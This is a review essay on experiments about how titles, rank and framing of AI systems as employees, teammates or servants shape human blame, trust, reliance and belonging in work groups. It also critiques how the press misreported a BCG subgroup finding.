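When an experiment finds no overall effect but does find one in a subgroup, it matters whether the researchers chose that subgroup in advance, because anyone who splits a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group in which a label appears to work. Bedard (2026) registered the study in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* three days before the experiment began. The public part of the registration lists the outcomes, including error detection and requests for review, and the planned sample of about 790. It doesn't mention a comparison by organisation chart, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public. Wiles and colleagues call this comparison their main test of differences between groups of managers, but do not state that they registered it.

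The researchers asked about the organisation chart in the earlier survey, so the labels can't have influenced the answers. They also had a theoretical reason for the comparison. But the random assignment balanced the three versions by department, how often people reviewed others' work and how much they used AI, not by whether their company listed AI agents on its chart.

The working paper doesn't give the size of the subgroup in the experiment. Its estimates for the subgroup, the other managers and the whole sample are consistent with each other if the subgroup was about 23% of the sample, the same share as in the survey. That would be about 185 people, or roughly 60 for each version of the text. The accuracy figures are based on fewer people, because 100 of the 813 managers handed in no usable review.

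The groups were small, so the size of the effects is very uncertain. The label changed F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 8 points more in the companies that list AI agents than in the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points. For requests with tickets at stake, the difference was 25 percentage points, with a range of 8 to 42. The two shifts in responsibility were significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, so the evidence is weakest for the part of the result that the theory most depends on.

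Wiles and colleagues made this comparison for 24 outcomes. Four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. The four are not independent, because F1 depends on recall, and the match between performance and review requests depends on both recall and the requests. That leaves two separate findings, fewer errors caught and more reviews requested, and the second is more secure.

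Companies that list AI agents also differ from the rest in ways that might explain the result:

| Managers who said that | AI agents on the chart | None on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Their company has more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| They are managers, not directors or executives | 43% | 30% |
| Their direct manager encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
| Their organisation discourages AI use | 18% | 9% |
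| They use generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |

The researchers repeated the analysis with daily AI use, the technology industry and company size in place of the organisation chart, and none produced the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the chart is just a proxy for enthusiasm about AI. They did not test rank in the same way, although the subgroup had a higher share of lower-ranking managers, who may be more used to passing documents upwards.

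In companies with up to 1,000 employees, calling the AI an employee raised its share of the responsibility by 5.5 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. In larger companies, where AI agents appear more often on the organisation chart, the share hardly changed. If managers shifted responsibility to an AI employee only where the idea was already familiar, the effect should have been stronger in the larger companies.

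To show that the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the results, Wiles and colleagues reran their model with the human Alex as the point of comparison, and again found that the effect of ALEX-3 depended on the organisation chart. This check is weaker than it looks because only the baseline changed, so the model's estimates of that dependence have to be the same. The separate estimates for Alex are better evidence. In the subgroup, reviewing Alex's drafts was associated with higher accuracy and fewer requests for review than reviewing the tool's drafts, the reverse of the pattern for ALEX-3.

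The experiment also did not measure whether managers thought of ALEX-3 as a tool, a supplier or a colleague. When asked who had drafted the documents, 89% of the ALEX-3 group answered correctly, compared with 76% of the tool group. The study is therefore about how the AI's role was presented to managers, and how they perceived that role remains a guess.

### The figures in the press

Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Lisa Krayer presented the study in Harvard Business Review in May 2026. BCG's own summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It mentions more than 1,200 managers but omits the subgroup and the null result. O’Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), repeats the 18% figure and adds that participants were 44% more likely to escalate questionable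 work. *The New Excuse*, by Korn Ferry, another consultancy, applies the subgroup's figures to managers in general and reports the 23% of managers as 23% of firms.

An 18% drop can't describe all the managers, because a fall of even 10% was unlikely for them as a whole. The number isn't in the March working paper either. The closest figure is the subgroup's decline in recall from 0.37 to 0.30, about 19%.

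In a different part of the study, participants in the AI employee group reported 7% more concern that AI would replace them and 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, gives a similar figure for professional identity but rightly links it to how leaders talk about AI.

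| Claim | Made by | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 18% fewer errors caught | BCG, O’Donnell | Experiment, subgroup only |
| 16% worse at spotting mistakes | Korn Ferry | Experiment, subgroup only (F1) |
| 44% more reliance on extra review | O’Donnell, Korn Ferry | Experiment, subgroup only (50% to 72%) |
| 7% more fear of replacement | Rogelberg | Survey |
| 10% less trust in how the workplace will use AI | Rogelberg | Survey |
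| 13% more likely to be unsure of their professional identity | BCG | Survey |

In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more worried about their jobs and trusted the company's plans less. They were also more optimistic about AI and more eager to adopt it, which the press accounts left out. The survey can't show that the leaders' words caused the worry. A company that talks about AI employees may also be cutting human jobs, which would give staff good reason to worry whatever it called the software. Rogelberg recalls that Lattice, a software company that announced AI "employees" in 2024, met with objections after laying off 15% of its human staff.

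The experiment is the better test, and it found no such effect. About 21% of managers in the tool group were worried about their job security, and the ALEX-3 label changed this by less than one percentage point. However, a 20-minute task with one fictional subordinate may be too little to make anyone fear for their job, and years of hearing the chief executive call AI an employee might still have that effect.

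Some accounts did report the main result. Krass writes that the differences between the groups were generally too small to be significant and names the subgroup, but he too lists damage to trust and professional identity among the experiment's findings. HCAMag notes that the label barely mattered to most managers.

All the authors except Wiles work for the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits commercially if they believe they need help deciding how to organise it. That is a reason to rely more on the working paper, which reports the null result in its abstract, than on BCG's summaries of it, but not a reason to dismiss the data. The advice to give each AI agent a named human owner and set minimum standards for review takes little effort to follow, and would be sensible even if the subgroup result were due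 to chance.

### Whether people who see agency in AI blame it more

A job title might shift blame to an AI by making it seem more like someone with its own plans. If so, people who perceive more agency in AI should also blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 mock-juror study. After dividing the fault in their cases, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure.

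Perceived agency and perceived experience were both only weakly correlated with the fault that jurors assigned to the AI. The correlation was 0.12 for agency, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.25, and 0.11 for experience. Even a correlation of 0.25 would mean that perceived agency accounted for only about 6% of the differences in blame.

This may be compatible with the close link that Gray and colleagues found between perceived agency and deserving punishment, because they compared characters as different as a baby and God, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared people's opinions of much the same chatbots. Agency can explain why people blame an adult more than a frog without explaining why one juror blames a chatbot more than another juror does. The jurors also rated the systems they used themselves, not the ones in the cases, and their answers to the agency questions were only moderately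 consistent, so there may still be a stronger link between blame and the perceived agency of a particular AI.

The circumstances of the case mattered more. Jurors put some fault on the AI in about 40% of judgements about a leaked manuscript and 37% of those about deleted business data, but in only 16% of those about a fake kidnapping and 10% of those about a weight-loss plan. The researchers had written the first two cases so that the company deploying the AI helped cause the harm.

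Jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about how independent it was. One assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it hadn't checked with anyone, and assigned no separate fault to the company, which hadn't been directly involved in the deletion. Another thought the AI in the manuscript case should not have repeated confidential text, but assigned it only 20% of the fault because it was the company's job to teach it not to. The first juror reasoned much as managers do when they ask why Kevin made a mistake.

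When the researchers then explained that the AI couldn't legally bear any fault, jurors reassigned its share in very different ways. Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share from 40% to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

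When American law holds an employer liable for harm that an employee caused, it adds the employee's whole share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues mention applying the same rule to AI as one argument for assigning the AI's share of the fault to the company that deployed it. Under such a rule, a company that treated its software as an employee would be responsible for all of the software's mistakes.

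## AI with a rank or job title

In the organisation-chart experiment, ALEX-3 always reported to the manager who checked its work. Other researchers have placed an AI level with people or above them. An AI's rank can come from a title somebody gives it, from its behaviour, or from the skill people observe in it. The railway could name its chatbot "campaign manager" before anyone has used it. The chatbot could start telling the marketing employee, unasked, which slogans to drop. Or its slogans could fill so many more evening seats than hers that she stops arguing with it. She might defer to it in all three cases, but for different reasons, and a study of one doesn't reveal much about the others.

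### Stars in an air-traffic game

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, varied the rank assigned to artificial teammates but kept their skill constant. In their experiment, 31 people in Australia played a simple air-traffic control game. They had to guide aircraft to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and enemy fire, and an artificial teammate recommended routes. The game software, not generative AI, produced all the recommendations, with the same error rates whichever teammate appeared.

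Each player held a two-star rank and worked with six teammates in turn. Three teammates had a man's face and a recorded spoken greeting, and three were silent and machine-like. In each set, one teammate wore one star (a subordinate), one wore two (a peer) and one wore three (a superior). Players flew four missions of up to 40 seconds with each teammate. Some missions involved more aircraft than others, and the aircraft were either drones carrying supplies or jets carrying passengers.

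The researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or steering the aircraft by hand as no trust. Strictly speaking, this measures reliance, because it doesn't account for whether players steered by hand because it was quicker, or whether the route they accepted was bad. Players accepted recommendations in about 21% of the 8,195 recorded decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for accepting a recommendation |
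|---|---|
| Subordinate compared with superior | 1.56 |
| The same, human-like teammates only | 1.53 |
| The same, machine-like teammates only | 1.68 |
| Machine-like compared with human-like | 0.68 |
| Hard missions compared with easy ones | 0.43 |

The odds are the number of accepted recommendations divided by the number not accepted. If players accepted 20% of a superior's recommendations, an odds ratio of 1.56 would mean they accepted about 28% of a subordinate's.

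Gall and Stanton had expected the opposite for human-like teammates, because soldiers often trust a superior's recommendation more than a subordinate's. They suggest that their players disliked taking orders. The players averaged only 2.9 out of 7 on a questionnaire about how far people should obey those above them. However, the experiment had no comparison group of more obedient people. Alternatively, players may have expected more from a three-star teammate and been more disappointed by the same errors. One player gave this as a reason for blaming the superiors.

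Players preferred a subordinate's advice to a superior's whether or not the AI teammate had a face, but rank made a clear difference to blame only among the human-like teammates. When players rated from 1 to 7 how far their partner was to blame for the team's problems, they gave the human-like superior 0.62 points more than the human-like subordinate. The gap was 0.92 points after hard missions, when players also blamed the human-like subordinate 0.73 points less than the machine-like one.

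In a 2004 experiment by Pamela Hinds and colleagues, people working with a robot supervisor felt less responsible than those working with a robot peer or subordinate, and they blamed the robot more. Gall and Stanton similarly conclude that people accept more blame when they work with a low-ranking, human-like agent, but their evidence is weaker. They asked players only about their partner, and players who blamed their partner less may have blamed the number of aircraft rather than themselves.

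The stars probably did not change how players saw their teammates' roles. After each mission, players rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower. The averages for all six teammates were between 3.75 and 3.95. Some players mentioned the stars in their comments, so they had noticed them. Gall and Stanton suspect that the question measured the teammate's performance, which was always the same. If so, it is still unclear whether players thought of a three-star agent as their superior.

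The human-like teammates also differed in hair and eye colour, so players may have responded to their looks rather than their rank. This can't explain the whole result, because players showed the same preference among the machine-like figures, which differed only in their stars. More seriously, the analysis of reliance appears to treat the 8,195 decisions as independent, although they came from only 31 people. A few players with strong habits could have produced much of the pattern, so the result is less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis of blame accounted for repeated answers from the same person.

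### Manager or assistant

Job titles are a more familiar way to give an AI a rank, and companies often choose them for marketing reasons. Wysa is sold as a "coach" and JoBot as a "psychologist", though the two therapy chatbots have nearly identical functions. The most common title is "assistant", which is meant to sound helpful. But a 2022 study of a sportswear shop found that people preferred a chatbot called a customer service manager to one called a representative.

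*When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared lower and higher titles for AI in three experiments. Participants read a short description of an AI service and, without using it, rated their willingness to use it from 1 to 7. The descriptions differed only in the title.

| Service | Titles compared | Willingness with the lower title | Willingness with the higher title |
|---|---|---|---|
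| Everyday work tasks | Task assistant, task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Tutoring | Teaching assistant, teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 |
| Improving a credit score | Credit assistant, credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 |

The higher title helped with work tasks and tutoring but hurt with credit scores. Yanit attributes this difference to how critical the task is, meaning how personal it is and how much harm a failure could do. In a separate test, 313 people had rated the tasks' criticality out of 7, giving work tasks 4.5, tutoring 5.0 and credit scores 5.4.

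According to Yanit, a higher title makes an AI seem more expert and independent when little is at stake. The AI then seems more humanlike and therefore more competent, which makes people more willing to use it. In a critical task, people feel vulnerable because they know less than the provider. They look for an ally, and "assistant" sounds like one. An AI with a higher status than theirs threatens their standing, and they defend themselves by seeing it as less human. The ratings fit this account. The "analyst" seemed less humanlike than the "assistant", whereas the "manager" and "teacher" seemed more humanlike than the assistants they were compared with. As in *What's in a Name?*, though, the evidence for the later steps is only correlational.

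Perceived risk offers a simpler explanation. Participants thought the credit analyst was riskier to use than the credit assistant, and this accounted for about as much of the drop in willingness as the path through humanlikeness and competence did. A human credit analyst often works for a lender and judges whether borrowers are likely to repay. Participants may have felt no threat to their status and wondered instead whether the analyst was working for them or for a lender, a doubt that the title "teacher" does not raise.

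The experiments also can't show that criticality caused the reversal, because each one used a different task with different titles. Participants in the credit experiment were older too, with an average age of 37 compared with about 30 in the others. A better test would try both titles on the same AI at low and high stakes, for instance by having a tax chatbot handle either a small refund or an audit. Yanit acknowledges that the study didn't test criticality this way.

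Gall and Stanton varied the stakes within one experiment, and their results don't support Yanit's explanation. Overall, players accepted advice about as often when the aircraft carried passengers as when it carried supplies. Among the machine-like teammates, players preferred a subordinate more strongly when only supplies were at stake, the opposite of what Yanit's theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect, because no real lives were at stake in the game and a jet with 23 passengers was worth as many points as a drone with 23 kilograms of supplies.

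The two studies' findings on high rank may also differ because participants had different relationships with the AI. A three-star teammate outranks a two-star player, but a "teacher" chatbot has no authority over a customer, who can close the window at any time. The title mainly suggests expertise. All of Yanit's titles, even "task manager", describe a service provider that carries out requests. People might welcome a highly qualified service provider but resent a superior with the same qualifications.

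The titles had small effects. If we randomly picked one person who had read "task manager" and one who had read "task assistant", the first would be more willing about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Yanit still suggests that developers may gain more from a good title than from expensive technical improvements, but warns that a title can lead users to trust wrong answers. The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion because a title does not improve the answers.

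### An AI that speaks up in a meeting

An AI's behaviour and skill can give it a rank even if it has no title. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of an office meeting between a team lead, three team members and an AI called TAI. TAI was a loudspeaker in a decorated clay pot, and it played lines the researchers had written and recorded.

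In two of the videos, TAI was competent. When asked how to collect everyone's holiday plans, it suggested marking them in digital calendars, where the lead could see any overlaps. In the other two, it gave poor advice, such as having everybody email the lead, who would then have to combine the plans. The researchers also varied TAI's initiative, having it either wait for the lead to ask its opinion or speak up unasked.

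Half the participants had supervisory jobs and answered as if they were the team lead. The others had a supervisor and answered as if they were team members watching the lead. Each cell in the table gives the leads' average rating, then the members', on a scale of 1 to 7.

| TAI's behaviour | Superior | Subordinate | Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, waited to be asked | 1.6 / 1.8 | 4.9 / 5.0 | 4.3 / 3.5 |
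| Poor advice, spoke up unasked | 2.1 / 1.5 | 4.6 / 5.9 | 3.2 / 2.9 |
| Good advice, waited to be asked | 2.3 / 2.5 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 5.4 / 4.4 |
| Good advice, spoke up unasked | 5.2 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 3.0 / 2.9 |

TAI seemed like a superior only when it gave good advice without being asked. When it gave poor advice unprompted, one participant compared it to a new employee who was still learning. It seemed most like a teammate when it gave good advice only when asked, though participants also saw it as something of a subordinate.

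This last result counts against the idea that an AI has to contribute without being asked to seem like a teammate. A system that gives good answers on request is closer to a service provider. But participants could rate TAI only as a superior, a subordinate or a teammate, so some may have chosen "teammate" to describe a helpful service provider.

The initiative shown in the videos was also rather rude. When the lead began a sentence about the next quarter, the competent TAI finished it for him, then did the same with several others. A person who did this would seem domineering too. An AI that waited for a pause and then pointed out a problem nobody had noticed might seem like a good colleague, but the study didn't include one.

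The human lead's reactions may also have affected the ratings. He corrected TAI when its advice was poor, but when it interrupted him with good advice, he gave way and said he had been about to make the same point. Viewers could have inferred TAI's rank from his deference rather than from its skill. If he had politely told it to wait its turn, the same good advice might not have made it look like his boss.

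Participants also noticed less difference in initiative between the two videos with poor advice than between the two with good advice. This could partly explain why initiative raised TAI's rank only when its advice was good.

### The lead's view and the team's view

People viewed a competent TAI more favourably when they imagined being the team's lead than when they imagined being a member. Those who imagined being the lead felt more positive about the situation when TAI gave good advice, and they described it as supportive. Those who imagined being a member watching him felt less positive, and one thought he consulted TAI because he had few ideas of his own. Ratings of the lead's accountability, meaning his sense of duty and responsibility, fell from 6.0 when TAI's advice was poor to 4.8 when it was good among people in a member's position, but only from 5.4 to 5.1 among people in the lead's.

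By contrast, people in the lead's position minded TAI's initiative more than those in a member's position did, and called TAI bossy and nosy. Some in a member's position admired how calmly the lead handled the interruptions. Managers may therefore underestimate both how much respect they lose by relying on a quiet, competent AI and how well their team thinks of them when they struggle with a pushy one.

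No participant rated the meeting from both positions, so these comparisons are between different people. Those who answered as the lead were supervisors in real life and those who answered as members were not, so their jobs may have shaped their answers as much as the position they imagined. With only 25 people in each group, such differences could affect the results. Because Ghosh and colleagues analysed 16 outcomes, a few of the weaker contrasts between the groups may also be due to chance. One of these weaker contrasts is that people in the lead's position were more inclined to see a TAI that spoke up as a superior. The contrasts in positive feelings are much clearer. The effects of TAI's skill and initiative are also more reliable, because every participant saw all four videos.

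### Servants and partners

Before chatbots became common, marketing researchers were already distinguishing partner brands, which present themselves as working with their customers, from servant brands, which present themselves as working for them. This is the closest earlier parallel to the distinction between AI as a teammate and AI as a service provider. It is useful because a servant has a low rank but is still human, whereas calling an AI a tool instead of a teammate lowers its rank and also makes it less like a person.

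Aggarwal and Mcgill (2012), in *When Brands Seem Human, Do Humans Act Like Brands?*, reported three studies of how thinking about humanlike brands affects people's later behaviour. People tended to act in keeping with a brand's image if they liked it as a partner or disliked it as a servant, so the effect of liking depended on the role, at least for brands. Suppose a bank has an image of thrift. Customers who like it as a partner would become thriftier, which Aggarwal and Mcgill explain by a wish to draw the partner closer. Customers who dislike it as a servant would also become thriftier, perhaps because people who can manage their own money don't need a servant to do it.

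*Do materialists prefer the "brand-as-servant"?* reports four studies in which materialistic consumers preferred brands that acted as servants, while other consumers preferred partners. Kim, one of the researchers, explained in a press release on Newswise that materialists want to dominate other people, but this is socially difficult, so a servant brand is the next best thing. The brand satisfies them only if it seems human, because dominating an object gives little pleasure.

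If the same holds for AI, some users will want their chatbot to seem human without wanting an equal. This fits Gall and Stanton's finding that players relied more on human-like teammates and more on subordinates. However, the experiment didn't measure whether players wished to dominate, and there are other possible reasons for the result.

*Falling out with AI-buddies* compared AI assistants seen as partners with those seen as servants in four studies of service failure. Earlier research had mostly found that treating an AI as a partner helps, but after a failure, seeing the assistant as a partner had several adverse effects compared with seeing it as a servant. Similarly, players in the air-traffic game blamed a human-like peer 0.65 points more than a human-like subordinate after hard missions. A company that presents its chatbot as a partner rather than a servant may therefore gain goodwill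 while the chatbot works but lose more of it when the chatbot fails.

Servants rank below the people they serve, but service providers such as lawyers and psychiatrists may have more say than their clients about what should happen. Research on servants therefore applies better to an AI that books meetings than to one that gives medical advice.

### Rank without authority

None of the AIs in these studies could give orders that people had to obey. The three-star teammates only made recommendations, and players rejected or bypassed most of the advice they received in the game. An employee who treated a human boss that way would soon be reprimanded. Yanit's participants could refuse the credit analyst without consequences, and the people who watched TAI interrupt the lead didn't have to work with it afterwards.

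The studies were also short. The air-traffic game took about half an hour, but even in that time one player reported first trusting teammates based on their stars and later based on the situation. A title probably matters most before people have seen the AI work. Over several months, the employee at the railway would learn how often its "campaign manager" was right, and an impressive title might then make its mistakes more annoying. None of the studies varied both title and skill, so they don't show how long a title can make up for poor work.

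In a real chain of command, much of a superior's power comes from the organisation. An employer can give an AI this power without giving it a title or making it seem human. If the railway required staff to write a justification each time they rejected one of the chatbot's slogans, many would stop rejecting them, and the chatbot would outrank the staff in practice even if its official title were "assistant".

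## An AI member in a small discussion group

A chatbot can affect a team even without a title. If it posts in the same chat as two colleagues, they may answer it instead of each other, and each may feel less valued. A study of one person and one AI can't detect this, because it includes no relationship between people. Researchers still often describe such pairs as teams. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teaming, 14 of 27 studies of one human and one AI used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination".

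*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026 by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 16 groups of two students and an AI with 17 groups of three students. The experiment took place in the autumn of 2025.

### The stranded climber

Each group had to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber stuck near a summit while a storm was building, and to justify the decision to the authority that would approve it. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the groups had about 18 minutes and typed in a shared chat. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and hadn't registered a route. They then had to consider how much risk rescuers should take for somebody who had been reckless, a question with no right answer for an AI to supply.

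The AI, called Clever Lamarr, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The researchers presented it as a teammate by instructing it to behave like a fellow student and to avoid customer-service phrases such as "happy to help". They also limited each message to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, as Graffius (2026) notes in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*.

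### How software scores a conversation

The researchers analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method from 2019 in which software estimates how similar in meaning each message is to earlier ones and records who wrote them. It doesn't measure whether a message is correct or kind.

Take an invented chat between Ana, Ben and an AI. Ana writes that the helicopter can't fly in this wind. Ben replies that a team on foot would have to leave before the wind gets worse. The AI adds that the group should weigh the climber's life against the rescuers' safety. Ana then mentions a hut halfway up where the rescuers could shelter, and the AI responds that the rescuers' safety and the climber's life both matter. With equally invented similarities, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the scoring would work like this:

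| Message | Compared with | Similarity | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben on leaving early | Ana on the helicopter | 0.6 | Raises Ben's responsivity and Ana's social impact |
| Ana on the hut | All earlier messages | 0.2 | Raises Ana's newness |
| The AI's second message | The AI's first message | 0.9 | Raises the AI's internal cohesion and lowers its newness |
| The AI's second message | Ana on the hut | 0.1 | Lowers the AI's responsivity and Ana's social impact |

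The method combines many such comparisons across the conversation. Responsivity is a person's tendency to take up what others have written, and social impact is others' tendency to take up what that person has written. Two more measures cover how much someone participates and how much meaning they pack into their words (communication density).

These scores are a better measure of whether students take up each other's topics than of whether they are courteous. If Ben had typed only "good point", Ana might have felt heard, but he would have scored low because his message had little in common with hers. He could also have scored well by explaining at length why her idea was bad. The researchers therefore had good reason to also ask students how they felt.

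### What happened in the groups

The AI participated more than either student in all 16 of its groups. If each of the three members had been equally likely to participate most, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 43 million. The AI kept returning to its own points, ranking first or joint first for internal cohesion in 14 groups, but it added less new content than the students, with lower scores for newness and communication density.

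The students did not ignore it. The AI's responsivity and social impact were about the same as theirs. But students who worked with it scored lower on both measures than students in all-human groups:

| Students' average | With the AI | All-human groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 | 34% lower |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 | 31% lower |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 | 0.69 points lower |

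Belonging combined students' ratings of how valued, accepted and connected they felt. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result for status was clearer, as students in the AI groups had a weaker sense that members shared voice and influence equally. This may have been an accurate observation more than a hurt feeling, since one member did talk more than the others. Unlike the three-star teammates in the air-traffic game, the AI had not been given a higher rank.

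By the software's measures, the students' own contributions seem to have been as good as those in all-human groups, with no reliable difference in newness, density or internal cohesion. The researchers suggest that the AI filled a place in the conversation where one student would otherwise have turned to the other. A survey described by Werdmuller (2026) in *AI can weaken relationships between people* suggests a similar effect among office workers who consult AI instead of their colleagues.

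However, the responsivity scores may reflect more than the exchanges between the two students. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, defines responsivity as a tendency to respond to one's peers in general. If the AI counts as a peer, a student could also have scored low by responding weakly to the AI.

Four tests found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group widened or narrowed after the news about the climber's recklessness. The researchers conclude that the disadvantage appears immediately. But with only 33 groups, these tests could easily miss a gradual change.

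### A missing student, a talkative model or a false peer

The groups with an AI had one human fewer than the others, so the AI may not have caused all of the differences. A student in an all-human group has two people who might value her ideas, while a student with Clever Lamarr has only one. If that person is shy or bored, nobody else can make up for it. Two students working together without an AI might have reported the same low sense of belonging.

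SmarterArticles argues that group size does not easily explain why each student participated less in the AI groups, since two people might be expected to talk more each than three would. This argument is weak if participation was measured as a share of the conversation. The figures in the earlier paper suggest that it was, because all-human teams average zero. If the AI takes more than a third of the talk, the two students must average less than a third each, whatever they think of the AI.

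The AI's talkativeness is another possible cause. The more of the conversation it took up, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52. With 16 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.81. Graffius also points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. Students who already felt awkward may have typed less, so their low mood may have come before the AI took up more of the conversation.

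The peer persona could also have caused the harm. People expect little attention from a search engine, but a supposed fellow student who keeps repeating himself may seem not to be listening. Every AI group had the same persona, so the experiment can't test this. It also can't show much about men, because only three were in the AI groups.

Different comparison groups would help to separate these causes. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) randomly assigned 414 people to 138 groups of three, some with an AI facilitator and some without. Every group had three humans, so a missing person can't explain any difference between the two conditions. Adding a quiet AI to some groups and a talkative one to others would test the second explanation, and introducing the same AI as an assistant instead of a peer would test the third.

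### An earlier AI that became the secretary

Choi and colleagues had already run a similar comparison with an AI based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In their study, 37 teams had two students and the AI, and another 37 had three students. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items, such as matches and a compass, by importance for survival after an emergency landing on the moon or in a frozen wilderness.

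This AI also dominated the discussion. It sent an average of 23 messages, compared with 17 from each student on its team, and its messages were nearly three times as long, so it wrote about two-thirds of the words. It again scored higher than the students on internal cohesion and lower on newness and density. But the students who worked with it were no less responsive than those in all-human teams. Their average scores were slightly higher for both responsiveness (0.092 against 0.08) and social impact (0.09 against 0.08), though neither difference was reliable.

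This result weakens two of the explanations for the mountain-rescue findings. The AI teams here also had one fewer human and a member who talked too much, yet the students' responsivity did not fall. The difference may be due to the task. People ranking the same 15 objects keep using the same words, so their messages will resemble each other even if they pay little attention to one another. In a moral dilemma, people can more easily make separate points without responding to each other. The two AIs also ran on different models, and with so few groups, the fall in the later experiment could be partly due to chance.

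Choi and colleagues did not report how much the students felt they belonged. *Coordinating Minds*, a conference poster from April 2026, offers some evidence that an AI member may weaken that feeling. In its randomised trial, students in human-only teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than students in teams with an AI.

In the chats from the GPT-4 experiment, students also changed the AI's role from teammate to service provider. The researchers had instructed it to build knowledge together with its teammates, and it had a random nickname like everyone else's, but students often recognised it by its flat tone and long messages. They then began to treat it as a secretary, asking it to go over the list again or put the items in order. They also deferred to its judgement about which items mattered, which gave it a good deal of influence over the result.

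One exchange shows why they may have preferred it in that role. After a team finished its list, a student typed "fire", slang for excellent. The AI replied that fire can't burn on the moon without oxygen, which was why the matches were in 14th place. A student had to explain that "fire" was an expression.

### Five weeks with the same AI

These groups met only once, and over several sessions people might get used to an AI or learn to work around it. For *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 student teams work with an AI named Alex Ivy in five weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat. This time the software limited the AI to about 30% of the turns so that it wouldn't crowd out the students. With about three students per team, that was still slightly more than an equal share.

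Alex Ivy came in two versions. The Cognitive Agent asked "what if" questions when a team agreed too quickly and brought up people whose interests nobody had considered. The Supportive Agent invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged contributions others had overlooked, but did not propose solutions. Both decided when to post.

Students rated the Supportive Agent as less helpful in every session the researchers analysed. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams that had it came to think better of their own collaboration. They started below the Cognitive Agent's teams and finished above them on a measure of whether members combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Positive emotion in students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern.

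This may be because the Supportive Agent's invitations slowly taught students to include each other, or because the students bonded over a teammate they found useless. The second explanation has some support, because teams that rated the AI less helpful improved more (a correlation of 0.64). But most of those teams had the Supportive Agent, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also made the same revision to both versions after the first session, which may have helped one more than the other. They left out the third session because of a technical fault.

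Students with the Supportive Agent used words such as "teammate" more often in their reflections than students with the Cognitive Agent, even though they found their agent less helpful. Nixon and colleagues warn that counting words doesn't establish what students believed. Still, the result fits Hoffmann and colleagues' earlier finding that people rate an AI's usefulness as a tool almost independently of its place as a teammate.

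Students found Alex Ivy more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, but students in the mountain-rescue groups felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. A company that tuned its AI for the highest helpfulness ratings could therefore leave people less room to contribute. *Out of sync* had no all-human teams for comparison, so it is still unknown whether the reduced sense of belonging fades over five weeks.

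### When nobody announces the AI

An AI member could affect a group because people know or suspect that it is software, or because of what it writes. The students who made the GPT-4 system their secretary were responding at least partly to what they believed it was. Yan, Han and colleagues tried to remove the influence of such beliefs by not telling people that an AI might be present.

For *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 adults online and analysed 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members. Every member was named Kevin, Stuart or Bob in the chat. The AIs wrote casually, made occasional small mistakes and were told never to reveal that they were AIs. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting. The groups talked for ten minutes about a survival ranking,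 a dilemma about a self-driving car or the plot of a film.

Participants could barely tell the disguised AI members from the humans. When the researchers asked afterwards, participants identified 31% of the AI members as AI and mistook 28% of the humans for AI.

The researchers gave some AIs a supportive persona and others a contrarian one. The supportive AIs encouraged people and looked for agreement, while the contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and disagreed. The table shows how much groups of two humans and one AI differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

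| Outcome | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 0.15 higher (uncertain) | 0.67 lower |
| Quality of the discussion | 0.59 higher | 0.86 lower |

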